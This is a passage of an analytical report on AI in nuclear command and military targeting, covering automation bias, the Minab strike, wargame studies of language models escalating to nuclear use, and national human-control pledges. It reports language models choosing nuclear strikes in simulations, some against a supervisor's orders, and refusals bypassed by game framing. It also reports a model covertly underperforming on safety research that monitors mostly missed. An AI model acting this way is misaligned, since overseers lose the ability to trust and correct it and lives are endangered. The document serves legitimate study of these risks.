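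The model also gives a reason why people check good advisers less. If α is the chance that the subordinate's preferred project is also the boss's, a boss who checks nothing still gets what she wants with probability αe. Her gain from informing herself is therefore proportional to 1 − αe. If blind trust gives the right answer 90% of the time, checking can help in one case out of 10. At 99.9%, it can help in one case out of 1,000, and a busy person will sensibly spend less effort on it. For a nuclear launch, checking would still be well worth the effort at those odds, but an officer would have to keep it up through years of correct readings.

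The comparison with companies is imperfect. A manager may push a project because it would enlarge his department, whereas a warning program mostly misleads people by being wrong. The uninformed boss in the model accepts proposals because they are usually worth accepting, but a president who can't judge a warning can wait, since submarines would probably survive to retaliate. If he has decided in advance to wait in such cases, a mistaken warning is much less likely to lead to a launch.

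### From the satellite to the president

In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) follows the American response to an imagined Russian attack from the first ambiguous heat signatures to the launch order. Most people in this sequence work from a summary of what the people before them saw, and AI could help write that summary at every stage.

| Stage | Who has the formal right | What AI could do | How it could steer the decision |
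|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Warning crews | Separate missile launches from sunlight, debris and faulty readings | Nobody sees the signals it discards |
| Threat assessment | Commanders, in a series of conferences | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports | A single confidence figure can hide a disagreement between sensors |
| Options | Military planners | Suggest responses and predict the enemy's reaction | The president chooses from the list he is shown |
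| Order | The president | Summarise the situation and recommend a response | He may have no other information |
| Transmission | Command centres and launch crews | Check codes and route messages around damage | A new route could leave out someone who should take part |

Automation reached the first stage long ago. Hays traces the automatic filtering of radar signals to warning systems designed in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites could recognise missile plumes automatically. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using each object's speed, shape and altitude. AI would move into threat assessment under plans that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in September 2026 for technology to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources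 and find connections that analysts might miss.

Specialists seem to disagree about whether nuclear command already uses AI, mostly because they mean different things by the term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, finds AI already present in early warning and signals processing, but it counts older programs that follow written rules as AI. Shanahan, who had newer kinds of AI in mind, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points.

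Threat assessment matters most, because it is where officers compare satellite data with radar data. If a single program reads both and reports that an attack is 97% likely, an error in that program affects its reading of both. The officer who receives the figure may not know that the radar detected nothing.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system responsible for combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. A realistic exercise, after all, supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would. But whether the system would have made this mistake depends on where engineers had connected it. The satellites and radars detected nothing that morning, so a system that received their data directly could have noticed the contradiction.

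The way information is presented can also steer a decision. The federation's report compares a green box with the words "missile fueling identified" to a flashing red one that announces launch preparations. Both could describe the same satellite picture, so a designer who chose between them years earlier would have some authority over a decision in which he took no part. Hays classes software that sorts and prioritises information for commanders as a medium risk, below AI recommendations that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure. But a leader knows when he has received a recommendation, whereas he may never learn what the sorting left out.

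Lin describes the extreme case, in which an automated chain starts with satellite data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A person would still give the order, so a human would technically be in the loop, but the leader would have only the information the system gave him. Lin also notes that nobody has clearly said whether "the loop" covers the assessment of warnings or only the launch itself.

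AI might still give leaders more real control. Hays suggests that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more people. Some participants in the federation's workshop feared that fast analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide faster. Nobody has tested whether AI gives leaders more time than simpler changes would.

### Too much trust and too little

A crew can have the right to refuse but little information on which to base a refusal, as happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot battery, which uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles, destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and had received no signal identifying it as friendly. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had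 about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not covered false alarms enough.

On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and units' habit of relying on the automatic settings made it worse. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Their deference was partly a matter of policy, so telling individual soldiers to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

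People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Hays uses the same disaster to warn about automation that leaves people too little time to think. The two accounts are compatible, because a rushed crew can reject good information as easily as it can accept bad information.

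Algorithm aversion is the failure to accept good advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn looked for both errors in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received a suggestion, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

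Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that when the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI changed 20% of their answers, those with a moderate background changed 25%, and those with the most changed 16%. They concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take the advice. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so it is better evidence of how people treated an unfamiliar technology than of how they treat AI now.

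In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

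The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5% of answers) than when it had not (4.6%), whether the adviser was a human or a machine. A commander would want this, provided the descriptions of the testing are true.

These results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, they knew more about AI, and they answered three years later than the public did. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct during practice. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm.

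The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it probably includes many trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The figures therefore don't prove that people reject good advice nearly half the time.

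Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's model. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, if the officer defers to the original machine nine times in ten, false launches happen about once every three years instead of once every 270.

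No one knows how often a real officer would defer to a machine. Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov rejected another in 1983, so people do not always believe a machine that reports an attack. But the officers in 1979 and 1980 could check other sensors, and the participants in these experiments could look at the picture again. A president looking at a computer's conclusion has much less to compare it with.

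### Checking targets in Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about rushed human approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also described an error rate of about 10%. In 20 seconds, staff could catch the mistake if the system had marked a woman, but they could hardly tell a fighter from a male relative or neighbour.

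The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and point instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. Israeli forces' use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza is well established, but the usual length of a review is not.

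If Kahn and colleagues are right, people still controlled the system, but they made the important decision before the review began. A commander who accepts a 10% chance of error instead of 5% doubles the expected number of mistakes before anyone reviews a name. Reviewers who follow that standard may be doing what their superiors want, in which case the mistakes would come from a policy people chose rather than from automation bias.

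In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite, drone and intelligence data and uses Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more attention than that, because many people worked at once and military planners had prepared some of the targets long before.

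One of the first strikes, on 28 February, hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

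Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the site was probably on a list that analysts built over many years. Human reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but a current photograph would have given them little reason for doubt unless they compared it with older ones. Albergotti adds that AI could have caught the mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

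Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that officials familiar with the inquiry said some staff relied too heavily on the AI system Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws. The officials also blamed cuts in the staff who protect civilians, and the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finish the target lists.

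The two explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and others may have stopped looking for such errors because they thought software would find them. That would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. If these accounts are correct, an old database entry influenced the strike more than anyone with the right to cancel it did.

The public still doesn't know how long anyone reviewed the Minab target, or whether anyone compared the images. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans made the final decisions about what to attack. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final call at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, in late October. Even if both men are right, we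 don't know whether humans had real authority over the strike, because a person can make the final call without checking anything.

Maven also reduces the number of people who could notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of the 2,000 were probably not there to question targets, but some might have known that a building had become a school.

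Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. This could help, because software can compare thousands of old and new photographs. It could also repeat the problem. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad targets alone, and the army adds software that independently catches 80%. Together they should miss only 2%:

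0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

If the reviewer relaxes because of the software and now catches only 50%, together they miss 10%, exactly as many as the reviewer missed alone:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The army would have bought the software and gained nothing, although everyone involved could truthfully say that two checks had replaced one.

### How people might keep real control

Supporters of human approval can accept all of this and reply that armies have set up the approval process badly. The person approving needs training, a second source of information, and enough time to use both. Proposals for nuclear command mostly try to provide these, but the evidence for the proposals varies a great deal.

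Independent sources have the best record. They exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes, which is a better test than any laboratory could offer, although those alarms were few and none came during a war. To keep this protection, engineers would have to show officers the satellite and radar results separately, even if an AI system also combined them. A second source is also less useful if nobody knows how far to trust it. Hays notes that the Pentagon plans to rely on many more satellites, some of them commercial, and that not all will have passed the strict certification that nuclear systems require.

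The West Point results give some experimental support for training, but only from cadets looking at pictures of aircraft. The Patriot inquiry suggests that training should include practice at recognising false alarms, because practice at recognising attacks does not teach that skill. The federation also recommends training people to think critically while working with AI under severe stress. Nobody has published an experiment that tests such training on the officers who assess nuclear warnings or on presidents.

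Better displays may also help. Hays wants AI systems to show their reasoning in steps that people can follow, and to present leaders with trade-offs instead of a yes-or-no choice. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite supports designs that make people verify an answer themselves. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, so people still need to examine the evidence separately.

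The simplest way to give a leader more time is to remove the need for a quick decision. Lin notes that a country without missiles in fixed silos would not have to launch them on warning to save them from destruction. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo missiles, which its government has long regarded as an important part of deterrence. The federation more modestly proposes that officials compare any new AI system with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology that might gain the same time at less risk. No such comparison has appeared in public, but researchers could start by giving officers identical false warnings in a simulator, with an AI summary for some and ten extra minutes for others.

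Lin also offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the result.
- They can compare the result with a known right answer.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Some independent means exists to limit the damage if the AI fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while software that judges within minutes whether an attack is under way meets few. Lin advises officials to consider the conditions together and to be more cautious when fewer hold. But merely counting them could mislead officials, because a use that met every condition except the first might still start a war. Nobody has tested whether officials who follow the conditions make safer choices.

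The federation recommends barring AI from launch authority and setting explicit standards for judging every other proposed use. Participants in its 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for such judgments. Shanahan suggests a rule that officials could adopt sooner, requiring intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A leader would then at least know which reports to question, but might not have time to do so in a crisis.

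The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These independent, periodic reviews examine how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. The organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that older reviews assumed that systems work largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that both assumptions may be wrong for AI. The organisation also wants governments to find out where AI already influences intelligence, targeting and decision support, because many officials don't know.

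The United States completed such a review in 1992, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, but that was long before today's AI. A review can find faults, but nobody can measure how many accidental launches it prevents. It could produce better evidence about whether people really control the decision if it included surprise drills, in which officers received convincing false warnings and reviewers counted how many objected. The drills would need to be kept well away from the live system, since the false alarm of November 1979 began with test software.

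## Whether more capable models make safer decisions about force

An optimist might expect the advice that models give leaders and officers to improve without special effort, because a model that can prove hard theorems should also be able to avoid a needless nuclear war. Researchers can't test this in a real crisis, so they have put models in charge of invented ones.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which five language models acted as rival governments in a simulated world. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

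### Twenty-one simulated crises

A February 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, found that nuclear use was far more common. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

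*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) asked both players on each turn to assess the situation, predict the opponent's move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither player saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action had a score hidden from the models, which saw only descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a single battlefield ("tactical") nuclear strike scored 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

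The widely quoted 95% figure means that 20 of the 21 games included an action with a score of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) correctly gave it as a share of games. Singer wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which sounds like a share of decisions. Payne's paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The results for each model are consistent with both figures.

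The nuclear-use category also includes two threats above 450, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic strike. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without any weapon going off, although Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that battlefield weapons were used in almost all the games.

A share of games will always look worse than a share of decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns and so gave the two players about 31 choices between them. If each choice had only a 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of all games would still include at least one:

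1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A 9% chance per choice would be enough to produce the 95%. This is only a rough guide, because one strike tends to provoke another, so the choices in a crisis are not independent.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the program turned both into all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this result to show how easily an accurate headline about the study can mislead.

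The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and won outright if it gained enough. This helps explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. In one of the seven scenarios, players were also told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. Norbert Wiener's worry about machines that win war games on points applies well to this tournament.

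The differences between models are more useful than the 95% figure because, in this game at least, the model that understood its opponents best was not the most restrained. Claude predicted its opponents' moves most accurately and won the most games, but it also crossed the 450 line most often, in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. It never went as far as all-out war.

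Restraint did not always look like good judgement either. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons, and it lost all four of its games against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate against it. With a deadline, it crossed the 450 line in all eight games and won six. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios, such as a threat to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

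### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Most of the weaknesses of a 21-game tournament come from its size and its rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with no opponents or points, released in December 2026 by the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 were about crises and the rest were about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. The researchers made 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios, then put each prompt to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

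In the crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

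The same model often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which should not have changed the advice.

| Model | Crisis prompts with the same answer all five times | Crisis prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
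| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An adviser who, given the same facts, recommends a nuclear threat once and something milder the next time is unreliable, however clever the reasoning. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended against escalation more often than any other, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

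The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different policies. In a smaller check that let models explain alternatives, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

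To test the effect of wording, the researchers added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. When the added sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

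A model's behaviour in crises was also a weak predictor of its behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models by their fitness to advise on nuclear policy. There are no correct answers to grade against, and a country sometimes has good reasons to make a threat.

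### One model in three experiments

Both studies included GPT-5.2, as did a third by Rian Touchent, a language researcher in Paris. Its results differ so much across the three that no single number could describe how readily it would use nuclear weapons.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use, as each study counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
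| Payne | A long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | The last move of a game it had orders to win, against an enemy that couldn't retaliate | Every run in English |

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to win. The enemy had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version the country was losing and had no other way to win, in another the two sides were level, and in the third the country was about to win anyway. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in each of four languages.

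The language of the prompt had a large effect on some models. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. To find the cause, Touchent used the version where the model was already winning and kept the prompt in English, but told the model to reason in Japanese. Launches fell to 37%, from 93% with English reasoning. The Japanese reasoning often included moral costs that the prompt had left out. The models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese, so changing the language would not be a general remedy.

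*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that the goal may matter more than the model. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first two versions of the game, the players set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

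Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear weapons and wargames, suspect the models' training data instead. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they observe that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where they never reach the training data. Both explanations could be right, since an order to win might lead a model to draw on this literature. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that their games cannot settle the question.

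### Whether newer or stronger models hold back more

Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* said little seemed to have changed in the two years between the first escalation studies and Payne's. Models rarely used nuclear weapons in the 2024 results, but did so in 95% of games in 2026. These figures can't show a trend in either direction, because Rivera and colleagues used different rules, prompts and ways of counting from Payne.

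A 2025 study by Xu and co-authors is more directly relevant because it tested 12 models, including some that OpenAI built to reason at length. According to Fujimoto and Benz, better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in the study's simulations, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This counts against the idea that stronger reasoning is enough to make a model safe, although reasoning is only one part of capability.

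Touchent's experiment allows a rough comparison of smaller and larger models from the same company. These are the launch rates in English:

| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (largest) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash 3 (smaller) | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 (larger) | 100% | 100% | 53% |

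Haiku, the smallest Claude model, was the least likely to launch when it was losing. Opus, the largest, was more selective than Sonnet and launched only when it had no other way to win. Greater capability may have helped Opus avoid unnecessary launches, but it still destroyed a defenceless country in 90% of the runs where a launch was the only way to carry out its instructions. Five models from two companies are too few to establish a pattern, especially as Haiku was also an older version.

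An informal test of newer models is no clearer. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 civilians when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 cases when those civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. One blogger's experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a new model can have faults nobody was looking for.

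The published studies do not show whether stronger models escalate less. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all tested models that were no longer the most capable by December 2026. A better study would give the same scenarios to several generations of one company's models, repeat each scenario many times, and include human experts.

Few studies compare the models with people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and co-authors gave language models and national security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the people. Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options. Neither Payne's tournament nor the benchmark included human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. It would also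 be unfair to compare the models with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945 but had far more to lose than players in a game.

### Objections to the simulations

A model that knows it is playing a game may do things it would refuse to do in a real situation. Touchent's method supports this objection. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. This removed refusal, which may have been the safest answer.

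But the objection can't explain everything, because Jensen and colleagues asked for advice to real countries and the models rarely refused. Framing a request as a game easily avoids refusals, which is itself a weakness because military staff regularly rehearse real plans as games. Human players have a similar problem. League and Dawson note that wargames push people towards action more strongly than real life does.

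Panda and Reddie have a different complaint, that these experiments show how models behave but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. Payne largely agrees, and wants researchers to compare models with known patterns of human reasoning before using them to study strategy. But anyone deciding whether to use a model as an adviser needs to know how the model itself behaves.

A more basic objection is that no leader would put such a question to a chatbot. Singer thinks leaders would neither hand over the decision nor follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Payne accepts that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but he replies that models are beginning to support human strategists and will soon have a part in lesser combat decisions, where the same habits of deception and risk-taking could do harm. Jensen and colleagues add that a model can influence a nuclear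 decision through the assessments and options that reach a leader. Such influence is the more plausible danger, but the simulations measure it only indirectly, because they record what a model recommends, not whether anyone would accept it.

Finally, critics can object that the results depend on the scenario. The researchers mostly agree, and some consider this the main finding. Payne argues that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so safety tests have to vary the time pressure as well as the story. For example, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have badly misjudged the model.

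### Why capability and reliability part in war

A model can become more capable without becoming more reliable in war, partly because it has no record of nuclear wars to learn from. Data from other wars may not help much. Singer points out that records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are poor preparation for today's conflicts. Simulated wars could supply many examples, but a model that practised on Payne's game would mostly learn that escalation wins territory.

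In war, an opponent also wants the AI system to fail. Singer writes that an AI system fit for nuclear decisions would have to withstand enemies who manipulate its input data, and that engineers have found this kind of robustness very hard to achieve even as AI has become more capable. China's armed forces have held wargames on how to deceive an enemy's AI.

A program can play Go at a superhuman level and still lose easily to an opponent who knows its flaw. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats the best professionals. He had learned a strategy that another computer program found by searching for the Go program's weaknesses.

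Suppose a warning system misreads only one in 1,000 possible disguises for a missile convoy. An enemy who picked a disguise at random would almost certainly fail. But an enemy with a copy of the software could try 3,000 different disguises on it and would have about a 95% chance of finding one that works:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The enemy could then use that disguise every time. If engineers made the system ten times more accurate, the enemy would need about 30,000 attempts, which a computer might make in a night. Keeping the software secret, changing it often, and checking its conclusions against a different kind of sensor would all make the search harder. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this weakness because they don't search for the worst case.

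A capable model may also underperform without telling anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research into making AI more capable. The earlier, weaker GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks but did not find the exact cause. The company's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

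OpenAI's finding concerns coding, and nobody has shown that the model would behave this way in military work. More capable models are also not always less dependable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test environment less often than weaker predecessors did. But military tasks raise many ethical doubts. If a model openly refused to assess a target, an officer could give the job to someone else, but if it quietly produced a poor assessment, the officer might rely on it, particularly after years of good ones. An armed force that replaced its model with a stronger one would therefore need to retest reliability from the beginning, including on work the old model had done well.

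## Whether governments will keep nuclear launch decisions with people

A government can refuse to let an AI model order a nuclear launch, however capable the model is. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have publicly endorsed some version of that refusal. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes this as a broad but loose consensus. The table shows each country's commitments, drawn mostly from that fact sheet.

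| Country | Commitment | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep "a human 'in the loop'" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) | What the human must do |
| Britain and France | To "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions (August 2022, with the United States) | Which actions are critical |
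| China | Affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (November 2024, with the United States) | Everything before the decision |
| Russia | Says that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Which people, and what makes their role decisive |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (February 2026) | What counts as control |
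| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use | What makes control meaningful |
| Israel | None listed | |
| North Korea | None listed | |

The American, British and French pledges are the broadest because they cover the information that reaches a leader as well as the leader's order. Two months before the joint pledge, Britain had promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. The American commitment began as a minor addition to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested the commitment at the White House in mid-2021, defence officials found it odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing.

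None of these governments has explained what "informing" involves, so a government might satisfy the pledge with an officer who merely forwards an AI system's threat assessment. The Arms Control Association finds that there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the US Congress declared that AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions" when officers carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This requirement applies only after the president has decided, so it does not restrict the AI advice the president hears first. The section also says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the way weapons function or the way crews check that an order is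 genuine, and it supports AI that could strengthen early warning networks. It is a statement of policy and contains no ban, reporting duty or penalty.

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi of 16 November 2024 is narrower still, affirming only the need for human control over the decision to launch. Singer describes it more strongly, as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that it was the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and that he wouldn't call it an agreement. He still counted it as a success, since China rarely makes joint statements about nuclear policy with the United States.

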